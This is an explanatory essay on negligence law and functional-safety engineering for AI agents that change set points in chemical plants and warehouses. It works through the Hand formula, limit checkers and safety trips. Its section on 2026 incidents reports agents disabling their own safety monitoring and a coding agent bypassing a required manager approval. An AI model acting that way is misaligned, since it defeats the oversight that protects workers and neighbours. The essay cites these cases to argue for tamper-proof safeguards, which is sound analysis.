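# The standard of care for AI agents that control industrial processes

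## How industrial processes are controlled and where AI agents come in

In US and UK negligence law, the standard of care is the level of precaution that a person or company must take, in the circumstances, to avoid injuring others. A company that falls below it and hurts someone as a result usually has to pay for the harm. Courts have long applied this standard to boilers, cranes and chemical plants, but they have had almost no time to work out what it requires for AI agents. An agent is a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) that has tools and a goal and takes actions without a person choosing each step. In a chemical plant, it might lower the temperature of a reactor. In a warehouse, port or mine, it might direct driverless vehicles.

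How much care such an agent requires depends heavily on the safeguards that already keep a bad command from injuring someone. Engineers have built many of these into most plants, for reasons unrelated to AI.

### From the sensor to the business system

Plant control consists mostly of loops. For example, a tank of liquid may have to stay at 80 °C. A sensor measures the temperature and sends the reading to a controller, an industrial computer that also moves the cooling valve. An operator has entered 80 as the set point, the value the controller should hold. If the reading climbs to 83, the controller opens the valve a little; as the reading falls back, it closes the valve again. The controller usually calculates how far to move the valve using PID control, which adds three terms: one proportional to the present error, one for the error accumulated so far, and one for how fast the error is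 changing. The calculation is simple, and the same inputs always give the same output. A single machine may need only one programmable logic controller (PLC), while a refinery has a distributed control system, made up of many linked controllers with shared operator screens.

Controllers also have interlocks, rules that block an action while some condition holds. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, give the example of a machine with a light curtain, a row of beams that detects a hand or a body. The interlock allows the command "set machine speed to 100 RPM" when the curtain is clear and blocks it when something breaks a beam. In their mixing tank example, the heater may turn on when the contents are at 40 °C but not at 92 °C. In both examples, the safe and dangerous commands are worded identically, so a program needs the current state of the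 machine as well as the wording to tell them apart.

Operators supervise the loops by choosing set points, answering alarms and switching a loop to manual when something looks wrong. The controller makes the routine valve adjustments. In most designs, an agent that "controls" a plant will do the operator's part of the job and change set points, leaving the loops to the controller.

Engineers often describe this arrangement with the Purdue model, which sorts a company's equipment and networks into levels. The version below follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries. Operational technology means computers that run physical equipment.

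| Level | What is there | In a chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | The thermometer in the reactor, the cooling valve |
| 1 | Local controllers | The loop that holds the temperature |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | The screens on which operators change set points |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Production scheduling, the archive of past readings |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Orders, purchasing, corporate planning |

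According to CISA and its partners, machine-learning models that make predictions typically work at levels 0 to 3, while language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. An agent that writes set points breaks this pattern because its commands go to level 2 or level 1, even though the model may run on a server far from the equipment. Problems that are tolerable in an office tool then reach those levels too. The risks the agencies list include prompt injection (an attacker's instructions hidden in text the model reads), models that lose accuracy as the process changes, and operators who lose the skill of running the equipment by hand.

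### The protection system

The control system keeps the process where the operator wants it, and a separate protection system shuts the process down if it passes a limit. Engineers call this shutdown function a safety instrumented function, or informally a trip, and grade it by how rarely it fails when needed. A typical trip on a reactor has its own thermometer, logic unit and valve, so it can cut the feed when the temperature passes the limit, whatever the control system is doing.

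The duplication protects against faults such as a broken thermometer. If the thermometer sticks at 80 °C while the reactor heats up, the controller does nothing, and a trip that relied on the same thermometer would do nothing either. Separate equipment also means that a bad set point, whether from a tired operator or an agent, does not disable the trip that is supposed to catch it.

Trips also have limits. A valve that has stood open for a year may jam when it has to close. A shutdown interrupts production, and restarting a plant can be hazardous. A trip covers only the dangers foreseen when the plant was designed, so it may not cover new ones that arise if an agent runs the plant in ways no operator has tried.

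Driverless vehicles have a rough equivalent. Fleet software gives each vehicle its route, and a laser scanner on the vehicle stops it when something enters the space ahead. The scanner works the same way whether the route came from a person, a conventional program or an agent.

A plant that uses an agent can add another barrier, a limit checker. This is a conventional program that sits between the agent and the controller and rejects any command that breaks fixed rules. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, built one for a real air-handling plant in South Korea, of the kind that supplies very dry air to industrial dry rooms. For every command, the program checked whether the set point was on the list allowed for the run, whether the value was in range and whether a person had recently changed something on the plant. It also checked the size of the step, the number of changes the agent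 had made in the past hour and the time since the last one. The program wrote the value only if the command passed every check, then read it back and logged it. Within these limits, the agents brought the controlled variable into its target range in 12 of 14 live runs.

### How much the agent may do alone

An AI agent has the least control over a process when it only advises the operators. Software at Evonik Oxeno's chemical plants in Marl and Antwerp works this way, although it is not a language model. As Evonik described it in November 2026, the software was trained on more than a million simulated operating states. A dashboard shows operators which settings would use the least energy, and the operators decide whether to use them. In its first applications, the software cut steam use by about 6%.

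One step further, the agent acts after approval. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) sets four levels of access for an agent that writes programs for PLCs: the agent gives advice in text; it displays code when an engineer asks; it sends the code for compilation when the engineer triggers that; and it loads the code onto the controller once the engineer has explicitly confirmed. The demonstration plant pushes coloured discs onto a conveyor belt, so little was at stake, but the same levels would suit a much larger plant.

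At the far end, the agent acts alone, as Joo and Kim's agents did, subject to the limit checker. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) worked lower in the control hierarchy. They replaced the PID controller with a language model that directly set the power of two laboratory heaters, and it performed about as well. Their general design still checks the agent's decisions. Each proposed move is tested in a simulation before it is applied to the plant, and a validator rejects moves that break the rules. If the agent finds no acceptable move within a fixed number of attempts, control passes to a cautious fallback program or to a person.

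A single product can offer all of these arrangements. Honeywell's Forge Cognition puts agents on top of the systems that heat, cool and secure buildings, with manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes. The autonomous mode was off when the product launched in October 2026. Suresh Venkatarayalu, the company's chief technology officer, expected to keep people in the loop for "probably next two to three years" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell*). After that, the company that runs the building chooses when to switch modes.

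### A spray-coating machine that takes spoken orders

Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface*, connected a language model to a working machine that sprays a polymer coating onto bundles of wire. A robot arm moves the spray head, and a PLC holds settings including speed, coating length and spraying pressure. The operator talks to the machine, mostly in German. One model turns the speech into text, and a second, a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3, chooses among three tools that read a value, write a value, or adjust a value by an amount or a percentage. When the operator says to start the process with 20% higher speed, the second model makes two tool calls. One raises the speed setting by 20%, and the other writes "Apply Coating" into a PLC variable, which makes the robot start spraying.

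No safety check inspects those calls between the model and the controller, as Taukoor and colleagues point out. Hofmann and colleagues themselves say that safety levels or human approval could be added. Without them, any protection has to come from the PLC's own program and the machine's guards. The model can look up the minimum and maximum for each setting, but in the published example it changes the speed without doing so.

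Before moving to the real machine, the team had tried five other models on a test rig with four settings, where each carried out between 45 and 49 of 50 commands correctly. The errors are more informative than the success rate. Told to reduce the motor speed by 10, GPT-5 left out a minus sign and raised it by 10. Another model ran its tools twice, so an increase of 20 became 40. GPT-5 mini's only counted failure was that it once asked the operator to confirm what was meant, which might well be scored as a success on a dangerous machine.

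A missing minus sign probably spoils some wire on a wire coater, but on a reactor it could start an accident. A simple limit checker might miss the error, since the correct and incorrect values can both lie within the permitted range. The design also does not fit neatly into either approval or autonomy, because a person starts every action but nobody sees how the model interpreted the instruction before the machine moves.

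### Developer, integrator, deployer

An injured worker looking for someone to hold responsible will usually find several companies behind the agent. The developer trained the model. To connect it to the plant's control system, the integrator wrote the tools, chose which set points the agent can change, and either built the limit checker or left it out. The deployer runs the plant or warehouse and put the agent to work there.

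These roles overlap in practice. Honeywell tested Forge Cognition at Voyager, Nvidia's headquarters building. To sort alarms, Honeywell used Nvidia's Nemotron model, which it trained further on its own engineering knowledge. So Nvidia was both developer and deployer, and Honeywell, the integrator, did part of the developer's work. The roles are much more separate for the spray-coating machine. A German university institute integrated a model that anyone can download, and the model's developer may never learn that the machine exists.

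### What companies run in 2026

Engineers used other kinds of machine learning to control industrial processes before they used language models. In 2016 Google reported that neural networks from its subsidiary DeepMind had cut the energy used to cool its data centres by up to 40%. At first the networks only recommended settings. By 2018 Google let them act directly. Every five minutes they chose new settings, which the local control system checked against its own limits before applying. In 2022 the Japanese automation company Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR announced that a reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and error, had run a distillation column for 35 days. Each of these systems processed only numbers and did the one task that engineers had trained it for. It could not read text, so it could not use a maintenance log, follow an instruction in English or be misled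 by a sentence.

Most of the "agents" that suppliers now sell to process plants do not act directly on the live controls. The agent that Siemens announced in November 2026 explains, checks and writes control logic for engineers who use its distributed control system. Emerson is adding agents to software for process simulation and production planning (Cassels, 2026, *Emerson adds AI agents to engineering, production software*). ControlRooms, a Texas company, launched agents in September that spot trouble in chemical plants early and help staff resolve it. A person stands between these agents and the equipment, but a mistake can still get through, for instance if an engineer approves faulty control logic.

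The product that comes closest to running a process plant is Experion Cognition, which Honeywell (2026) introduced in June for sale from the third quarter. It is part of the company's distributed control system and makes recommendations and automated decisions when something in the process goes wrong. Borouge International hosted a live proof of concept at its petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. Borouge still plans to develop it further, so Honeywell's claim to be bringing autonomous control rooms "into production" is somewhat overstated. Honeywell does not specify in its announcement whether the agents are language models.

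Honeywell's technology chief, Venkatarayalu, has been more guarded on stage. *'Sometimes it's more expensive than having humans'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him telling a conference in October that customers "really demand 99.9999%" accuracy while leading models "could be at 85%". These are round figures, not measurements, but they explain why the autonomous mode was off. At the same event, AJ Wijesinghe, chief AI officer of the water-treatment company Ecolab, said agent technology "is not matured enough" to run at scale on its own.

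Warehouse owners expect to move faster. *AI could make a quarter of warehouse decisions autonomously by 2028* (Peachey, 2026) reports on a survey in which more than half of the organisations expect AI to make or carry out over a quarter of their operational warehouse decisions by that year. The survey covers AI of every kind, not just agents. Nomagic already runs robots in live warehouses with a vision-language-action model, a relative of the language model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. According to company figures in *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots* (Constantin, 2026), this halved the number of times a robot's mistake forced a person to step in.

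In June 2026 Amazon presented a new version of Proteus, its driverless warehouse robot, that takes instructions in ordinary language. An employee states the job, and the robot "figures out the priority, the route, [and] the timing", according to an Amazon Robotics vice president quoted in TechRepublic's *Amazon's 'Proteus' Robot Heads to Europe in $11B Automation Push*. The existing Proteus works in 25 US fulfilment centres. Amazon was still testing the new version in its laboratories in July, according to Inbound Logistics' *Warehouse Robots At Your Service* (2026).

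Public sources describe many agents that advise, some that need approval before they act, and very few language models that change a live industrial process on their own, most of them in research settings. For now, a court comparing a deployer's conduct with what careful companies ordinarily do would find few examples.

### A reactor and a warehouse

Two invented cases give the dispute something definite to work on.

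In a hypothetical example, a chemical company lets an AI agent run a reactor that can overheat. The agent makes 200 set-point changes a day, or 73,000 a year. Without a safeguard, one change in 100,000 would cause a runaway, in which the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling can remove it. That would average 0.73 runaways a year. The reactor also has a trip, which shuts it down automatically but fails 1 in 200 times it is needed. A runaway would cost $50 million.

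A logistics company has driverless forklifts that carry their own laser scanners, and it lets an agent route them around its warehouse. One of the forklifts hits a worker.

People disagree about what these companies should have done beforehand and who should decide it. Some think ordinary negligence law is enough, and that a court can weigh the danger against the burden of avoiding it, as it does with any other machine. Engineers who work in functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly, argue that safety must not depend on the agent. Advocates of product liability would hold the maker liable for a defective product regardless of the deployer's conduct, and others want regulators to set minimum precautions before anyone is hurt. The four views differ on whether following a safety standard proves reasonable care, whether testing can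 show that an agent is reliable enough, and whether people can monitor an agent and override it in time.

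## The view that ordinary negligence law is enough

Some lawyers think courts should treat a company that lets an agent run a reactor like any other company that puts people's safety at risk. The court would ask whether the company took reasonable care in choosing, limiting and supervising the agent. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues for applying this test to deployers, whom he compares to doctors. A careful doctor still loses some patients, and likewise an agent's error does not by itself prove that its deployer was careless. The court would have to decide whether the deployer could reasonably rely on that agent for that job.

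Reasonable care has the advantage of adjusting to the facts. It requires little of a company whose agent controls the humidity in an office and much more of one whose agent heats a reactor, and it becomes stricter as safeguards get cheaper, without new legislation. It also distinguishes careful companies from careless ones. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), records that some members of a group IMDA convened objected to strict liability, under which a company pays for harm whether or not it was careless, because it treats firms that invest in testing the same as firms that do not. This objection is a little unfair, since a firm that pays for every accident still saves money by having fewer of them.

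Support for the view is narrower than it first looks. Herbosch defends negligence only for deployers. He would hold developers strictly liable, except where a deployer made an informed choice to take the risk or where society gets much of the benefit. Most of the Singapore group of over 20 lawyers, academics and officials thought only that many cases "may be capable" of being handled through existing common law, which includes contract as well as negligence. They expected claimants to have serious trouble proving their cases.

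There is also no obvious precedent, so any case about a reactor has to be argued from older law. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) and *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discuss many court decisions, but none about an agent that runs plant equipment, and IMDA doesn't discuss one either. A small Canadian case, *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), is closer than most. An airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation.

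### Duty and breach

Suppose the agent sends a bad set point, the safety trip fails and the reactor runs away. The release injures a contractor's scaffolder and a family living outside the plant fence. To win a negligence claim in the US or the UK, they must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused their injuries, and that they suffered damage of a kind the law compensates.

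Duty is the easiest element of negligence to establish here. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of US law that many state courts follow, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes others reasonable care. UK courts reach the same result for people whom an industrial accident could obviously injure. The Singapore group had doubts about duty, but its example was a personal-assistant agent that hacks a cloud provider and exposes strangers' data. The agent's supplier has no particular connection with those strangers, whereas a chemical company knows who lives next to its plant.

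In California, the company could not avoid liability just by saying that the agent acted on its own. Yao notes that a 2025 statute, AB 316, bars this defence for anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system.

Most of the argument would be about breach. Herbosch expects a deployer to choose an agent that suits the task, supervise it where practical, and keep reviewing whether to rely on it. If nobody can check individual outputs, breach depends more on whether it was reasonable to use the agent at all. He does not think that using an agent by itself raises the standard of care.

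This leaves open how much supervision is enough. US lawyers have a formula for that.

### The Hand formula

In January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke away from a pier in New York harbour and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in her. She sank. Her bargee, the man employed to look after her, had gone ashore the previous day. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether her owner was partly at fault for leaving her unattended. He wrote that this depended on the probability that she would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

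B < P × L

or, put another way, if the precaution costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. The harbour was crowded with wartime traffic and the January days were short, so Hand concluded that the owner should have kept a bargee aboard during working hours.

If one in 100,000 of its changes is dangerous, the reactor's agent would cause 0.73 runaways a year if nothing stopped them. The trip fails 1 time in 200, so it would miss 0.73 × 0.005 = 0.00365 runaways a year, or one in about 274 years. At $50 million per runaway, the expected loss is $182,500 a year.

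Now suppose that a limit checker costs $60,000 a year and stops 90% of the bad changes. It prevents $164,250 of expected loss a year, so leaving it out is a breach. Having a person approve every change would cost another $400,000 and catch half of the remaining bad changes. That would prevent $9,125 of the remaining $18,250 in expected annual loss, so the formula does not require human approval.

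| Precaution | Cost per year | Expected loss prevented per year | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit checker | $60,000 | $164,250 | Yes |
| Approval of every change, with a limit checker | $400,000 | $9,125 | No |
| Approval of every change, without a limit checker | $400,000 | $91,250 | No |

The answers do not depend very much on the agent's error rate, which may not be known this precisely. With the other figures unchanged, the limit checker is worth its cost if the agent makes a dangerous change more often than about once in 274,000. Adding approvals is worthwhile only if the rate is worse than about one in 2,300. Between those two rates, the company needs only the checker.

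The trip matters much more. Without it, the expected loss would be $36.5 million a year. With a limit checker but no trip, the loss would still be $3.65 million, and approvals that halved this would easily justify their cost. The company can do without a person approving each change largely because it has a good trip, so it needs to maintain the trip. If neglect let the trip's failure rate rise above about 22%, the company would need the approvals as well under the formula.

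A good lawyer for the scaffolder would argue that a person should have approved only the riskiest changes, not all 200 a day, because the claimant chooses which missing precaution to complain about and a cheaper one is easier to defend. Approving every change would cost $400,000 a year, or about $5.50 each. Approving only the four riskiest each day would cost about $8,000 a year. If nearly all the remaining danger lay in those four, the saving would be close to $9,125, just over the cost. The Singapore group similarly suggested that people authorise significant decisions and monitor routine ones.

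Real trials are less tidy. US juries usually hear about a reasonably careful person, not about B, P and L, although Abungu lists the same ingredients among the things they weigh: how likely the injury was, how bad it could be and what precautions were available. English courts also weigh these factors in negligence cases, without the algebra. (The "reasonably practicable" test in British safety legislation is a separate matter.)

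Some scholars reject this arithmetic. Gregory Keating, whom Abungu cites, argues that physical injury is special because it takes away a person's ability to lead their own life, and that the law should make companies avoid it as far as they reasonably can, even when the precautions cost more than the harm they would prevent. This could well change the result in a close case, but a court would have to count the harm at about 44 times its dollar value before the full set of approvals became necessary.

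### Causation and damage

The claimants must also show that the breach caused the runaway. Herbosch expects this to be difficult often. The usual complaint against a deployer is that it should not have relied on an agent, but a human operator might have made the same mistake.

Causation is easier to test when the missing safeguard is a limit checker. An engineer can take the fatal command from the log, run it through the checker that the company should have installed, and see whether the checker blocks it. Without a log, the claimants might rely on the 90% figure, since civil courts in the US and the UK only require causation to be more likely than not, though judges tend to be wary of bare statistics. Yao argues that if the company controlled the logging but has no proper log, a court could assume that the missing records would have hurt the company's case, or make the company disprove the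 claim.

The same standard of proof would defeat a claim based on the lack of human approval. A person who catches half of the bad commands would have had a 50% chance of catching this one, and the standard requires more than 50%.

When a claimant does not know what went wrong, US and UK courts can infer negligence from the accident itself under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from an English warehouse onto a man in the street. He could not say how it happened, but the court thought that barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless. The doctrine generally requires that the accident be of a kind that does not ordinarily happen without negligence, and that the defendant controlled whatever caused it.

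This inference suits the forklift better than the reactor. A forklift with a working laser scanner should stop for a person whatever route the agent gave it, so a collision suggests that somebody neglected the scanner or set it up badly. The reactor's trip fails 1 time in 200 even when it performs to specification, so its failure is weaker evidence of negligence. The agent weakens the inference further, because it may cause harm even when everyone involved took reasonable care, a possibility that worried the Singapore group. Control is also split, because the developer supplies the model and the integrator supplies the tools. But the deployer controls the reactor, the trip and the decision to connect an agent to them, and a court might find that sufficient.

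Damage is easy to establish for people with burns or damaged lungs, but much harder for a shop that loses a week's trade because the police closed the road. US and UK courts usually refuse compensation in negligence for purely financial loss. In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), a contractor's digger cut the power to a steelworks. The steelworks' owner recovered the value of the metal spoiled in its furnace and the profit on that batch, but nothing for the later batches it could not make while the power was off.

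Negligence law allows no claim without damage. The agent in the example would set off the trip about three times every four years, and each time the trip worked, nobody would have grounds to sue. A company could leave out the limit checker for decades without ever being sued. Supporters of negligence law would reply that companies and their insurers take future accidents into account, which is true of some of them.

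Negligence law also leaves a gap when the company has been careful. A company that installs the limit checker and takes every other precaution worth its cost still has a runaway about once in 2,740 years. The company has not been negligent when that happens, so the scaffolder and the family get nothing from it under negligence law. The Singapore group left open who should bear such losses.

### An error nobody could predict

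The main objection to using negligence law for agents is that a defendant is liable only for risks a reasonable person would have foreseen, and nobody, including the developer, can say which of 73,000 set-point changes will be wrong, or why. Abungu describes a line of scholars who worry about this, including Yavar Bathaee, who asked in 2018 how a court could expect a reasonable person to foresee what a system will do if the people who built it cannot.

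Herbosch replies that the law has never required a defendant to foresee the particular accident, only the category of harm. Abungu borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They were equally negligent because they took the same foreseeable risks.

This reply is very strong in the reactor case. The company bought a safety trip to stop the reactor overheating, so it can hardly claim that overheating was unforeseeable. Engineers understood the dangers of a wrong temperature long before anyone considered using a language model to set it.

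Foreseeability also matters when a court decides how far liability extends, a question called proximate cause in the US and remoteness in the UK. Two cases show how hard it can be to decide which accidents count as foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and it exploded and burned him. He won because burns were an obvious danger of leaving lamps near children, even though nobody could have expected an explosion. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a lid slipped into a vat of molten chemicals at an English factory. A minute or two later, the lid reacted in the heat and the vat erupted over a worker. The court accepted that a splash was foreseeable, but it treated an eruption from an unknown chemical reaction as a different kind of accident, so the worker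 lost.

An agent that overheats the reactor through a strange chain of reasoning resembles *Hughes*, because overheating is a familiar danger even if the agent caused it in an unusual way. An agent that chooses a combination of set points that produces a toxic gas no chemist had predicted is closer to *Doughty*. This could happen, since one reason to use an agent is that it may try settings no operator would.

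Herbosch's reply also assumes that current AI does specific tasks with easily identified dangers. He accepts that more general systems might cause harm of a kind nobody could anticipate. Language models are already quite general, but in a plant the range of possible harm depends mostly on the agent's tools. Joo and Kim's agents could only change listed set points on an air-handling plant, so the models' other abilities hardly mattered. If an agent can run its own code on the plant network, foreseeable accidents are much harder to list.

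### Abungu's argument, and whether it works for deployers

Abungu goes further than Herbosch and argues that agents are unpredictable because developers made them so. Engineers always leave some things out when they define a problem. The designer of a coffee machine, for example, specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, but ignores where the beans were grown. Abungu calls such decisions "abstraction choices". Developers of AI agents choose enormous neural networks over simpler models that people can inspect, because the networks perform better. They also choose to train a model towards a goal instead of writing out what it should do in each situation. Abungu argues that it would be unjust to let developers use the resulting opacity as a defence.

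US states differ on how a judge should decide whether the defendant owed a duty, and a claim can fail at this stage before any jury hears it. Oregon courts in effect presume that harm was foreseeable. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty but allow strong policy reasons to defeat it. New York courts look closely at the facts of each case, so a developer there might win early by arguing that nobody could have predicted the precise failure. Abungu's fairly modest proposal is that courts that take New York's approach should ask more broadly whether someone suffered personal injury because the developer's agent malfunctioned, was misused, or pursued something its users did not want. If so, the developer would owe a duty, but it could still win later by showing that it had been careful.

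One can doubt that developers have a real choice about using an opaque model. No simple, inspectable model could read a maintenance log and discuss it with an operator, so choosing an opaque model for this kind of product is close to choosing to make the product at all. Abungu more or less accepts this, writing that these choices are the reason the technology works as it does. Even so, anyone who picks an unpredictable technology for its benefits should not be able to use its unpredictability as a defence when it hurts someone.

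Abungu applies the argument only to developers, and only to personal injury. Part of it does not apply to a chemical company, which did not design the neural network and cannot make it easier to understand. But the plainer principle applies well, because the company chose an agent when it could have kept its conventional controller and human operators. With its integrator, it also chose which set points the agent may change and by how much. Members of the Singapore group similarly described an agent's degree of autonomy as a design choice by some or all of the companies involved.

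Abungu's reform is probably unnecessary for claims against deployers. It removes an obstacle to establishing a duty of care, but a chemical company's duty to its neighbours was never in much doubt. The dispute will be about breach, and Abungu thinks the existing rules on breach work.

### The agent incidents of 2026

The risks a reasonable company foresees depend on what it has been told. In October 2026, Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. The same month, ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the safety monitoring around them. IMDA mentions other cases, including a coding agent that got around a requirement for a manager's approval of a change when it could not reach the manager,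 who was off work.

English judges dealt with an ignored warning as early as 1837. In *Vaughan v Menlove*, neighbours warned a farmer for five weeks that his haystack was heating up and would catch fire. He said he would chance it. The fire destroyed two cottages, and the court held him to the standard of a prudent person, even if he had honestly done what he thought best.

A deployer whose agent gets around a safeguard in 2027 will be in a similar position if the deployer says it had no idea agents did this. But the incidents are limited as evidence of notice. They mostly happened in software and office systems, and US courts generally require earlier accidents to be reasonably similar before a claimant can use them to prove notice. An agent that weakens its monitoring is not much like an agent that picks the wrong temperature. The incidents also don't help someone whose accident came before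 them, because a court must judge the company on what it knew or should have known at the time.

They are most useful for one precaution, keeping the limit checker where the agent cannot alter it. If the agent can edit the file that contains its own limits, the 90% figure in the calculation means very little. Preventing this usually costs almost nothing when the system is being built. After the autumn of 2026, a deployer would struggle to justify leaving the precaution out.

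Warnings in a contract can have the same effect. The supplier in the Singapore group's hypothetical case tells users that its agent "may sometimes take unexpected actions" and that they remain responsible. The supplier includes this warning to protect itself, but the warning also gives the scaffolder's lawyer a document showing that the deployer knew the agent might act unexpectedly.

### Experts and the "Reasonable Agent Standard"

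A chemical company employs people who know far more about reactors than the average person, and US courts take such special knowledge into account. Herbosch would give that knowledge a lot of weight. He would apply a standard close to strict liability when the tool is simple and the deployer fully understands its limits. He would be more lenient when the system is too complicated for any deployer to make a fully informed choice, as with driverless cars.

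The reactor falls between the two. The company understands its chemistry better than anyone but hardly understands its language model. A sensible court would probably be strict about the temperatures the company let the agent set and more forgiving about why the model chose a bad one. This could reward deployers for staying ignorant by not asking the developer questions. Under *Vaughan v Menlove*, however, the court can ask what a prudent chemical company would have found out.

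Yao wants something more definite than "reasonable". The proposed Reasonable Agent Standard is a test of how developers design their systems, and it has four requirements:

- Before any high-risk action, such as one that is irreversible or affects third parties, the agent describes what it is about to do and gets confirmation.
- When people are likely to rely on its advice, it shows how certain it is and where its information came from.
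- During long tasks, it checks that it is still pursuing what the user wanted.
- The system keeps a record of instructions, actions and approvals that nobody can quietly change.

The standard is attractive for courts because they can check whether a product has these features without understanding the statistics of a neural network. Yao has not yet tested it against court decisions. It is also written for developers, though at a plant the integrator builds many of these features and the deployer decides whether to turn them on.

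Taken literally, the confirmation requirement clashes with the Hand formula. Any temperature change on a reactor that can overheat might affect third parties, so the agent would need approval 200 times a day, which is the $400,000 precaution that was not worth its cost. But Yao allows an informed user to relax the requirement within limits, and counts spending caps among the ways to meet it. A limit checker works much like a spending cap, but restricts temperature instead of money. The agent could change the temperature freely within a narrow band and ask a person before going outside it, which is roughly the same as the cheaper version of human approval.

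Another of Yao's ideas gives deployers only limited protection. Yao compares someone who gives an agent only a goal to someone who hires an independent contractor. US law generally does not hold the hirer liable for the contractor's methods, but Yao would then pass liability to whoever gave the agent too much freedom, and in a plant that may well be the deployer. US courts also make an exception for inherently dangerous work, where the hirer can remain liable for the contractor's negligence, and running a reactor that can explode is a good candidate for that exception.

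### Who can sue

The injured people so far have been a contractor's scaffolder and a family next door, but the person most likely to be standing beside the reactor is an employee, and in the US employees usually cannot sue their employer for negligence. Under state workers' compensation laws, they receive medical costs and part of their lost wages regardless of who was at fault, and in exchange they lose the right to sue. Most states make exceptions only for conduct much worse than carelessness, such as intentionally causing the injury. An operator burned in the runaway therefore usually could not sue the employer over the missing limit checker.

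The family can sue, and the scaffolder usually can too, although some states extend the employer's protection from lawsuits to a company that hires contractors. In the warehouse, a delivery driver hit by the forklift could sue the logistics company, but its own order pickers could not. In most states, the many temporary agency workers in warehouses could not sue it either.

In the UK, injured employees can sue their employers in negligence, and most employers must carry insurance for these claims. Germany is closer to the US, because its statutory accident insurance replaces most claims against the employer.

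This seriously weakens the idea that lawsuits will make US deployers careful, because it stops the people who work closest to the machines from suing their employers. Compensation premiums give employers some reason to prevent injuries, since they tend to rise for larger employers with more injuries, but they do so whether or not the employer was careless. Injured workers and their families often look for someone else to sue. In 1979 a parts-retrieval robot killed Robert Williams at a Ford casting plant in Michigan. His family sued the company that made the robot, and a jury awarded them $10 million.

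## The engineers' view that safety must not depend on the agent

Functional safety engineers do their work before a plant starts running, whereas a court in a negligence case looks back from an injury to what the company should have done. The engineers decide how rare an accident has to be, estimate how often it would happen with the planned equipment, and add protection until the expected frequency is low enough. If an agent ran a reactor, they would assume that it would sometimes send a dangerous command and make sure that a much simpler system would then stop the reaction.

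The engineers' main reference is IEC 61508, a standard for safety functions that rely on electrical or programmable equipment. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote it for every industry, and many have their own adaptation, such as IEC 61511 for chemical plants and refineries. Engineers' use of these standards does not settle how much weight a court should give them.

### From a hazard to a target

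Work under IEC 61511 starts with a hazard analysis. Engineers and operators usually go through the plant one section at a time and ask what would happen if a temperature, pressure or flow went too high or too low. They cover start-up, maintenance and emergency shutdown as well as normal running. For each dangerous event, they record its causes, possible harm and likely frequency.

They then compare that frequency with the tolerable risk, meaning the frequency the company will accept. IEC 61511 does not set this figure. Ed Marszal, who runs the safety consultancy Kenexis and has worked on the US committee for these standards since 1994, says some countries set numerical limits for fatal accidents affecting the public, while the US leaves the decision to companies. Suppose the company with the reactor accepts one runaway in 10,000 years.

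Layers of protection have to make up the difference between the two frequencies. Engineers credit each independent layer, such as a relief valve or a limit checker, with a reduction in frequency, and the trip has to supply the rest. They express the trip's share as a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the trip fails when it is needed. The PFD corresponds to a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4.

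| SIL | PFD, for a function that acts once a year or less | Dangerous failures per hour, for a function that acts more often or constantly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The reactor's agent would cause 0.73 runaways a year if nothing stopped them, and the company accepts 0.0001. The trip's PFD can therefore be at most 0.0001 ÷ 0.73, or about 0.00014, which is SIL 3. A limit checker that stops 90% of the bad changes leaves 0.073 runaways a year for the trip to stop, which raises the maximum PFD to about 0.0014, or SIL 2.

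The existing trip has a PFD of 0.005, which is 37 times the target without the checker and nearly 4 times the target with it. That PFD is within the SIL 2 band, but each band covers a factor of ten, and this reactor needs a trip near the better end.

Under the Hand formula, the shortfall might not be negligent. With the checker in place, reaching the target would cut the expected loss from $18,250 a year to $5,000, so the formula requires the improvement only if it costs less than $13,250 a year. An engineer working to the target would have to make the improvement even if it cost $50,000 a year. Companies do consider cost when they choose the target. A note in IEC 61511 describes a principle, accepted in many countries, that companies should keep adding protection until the cost becomes disproportionate to the improvement.

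### Testing the trip

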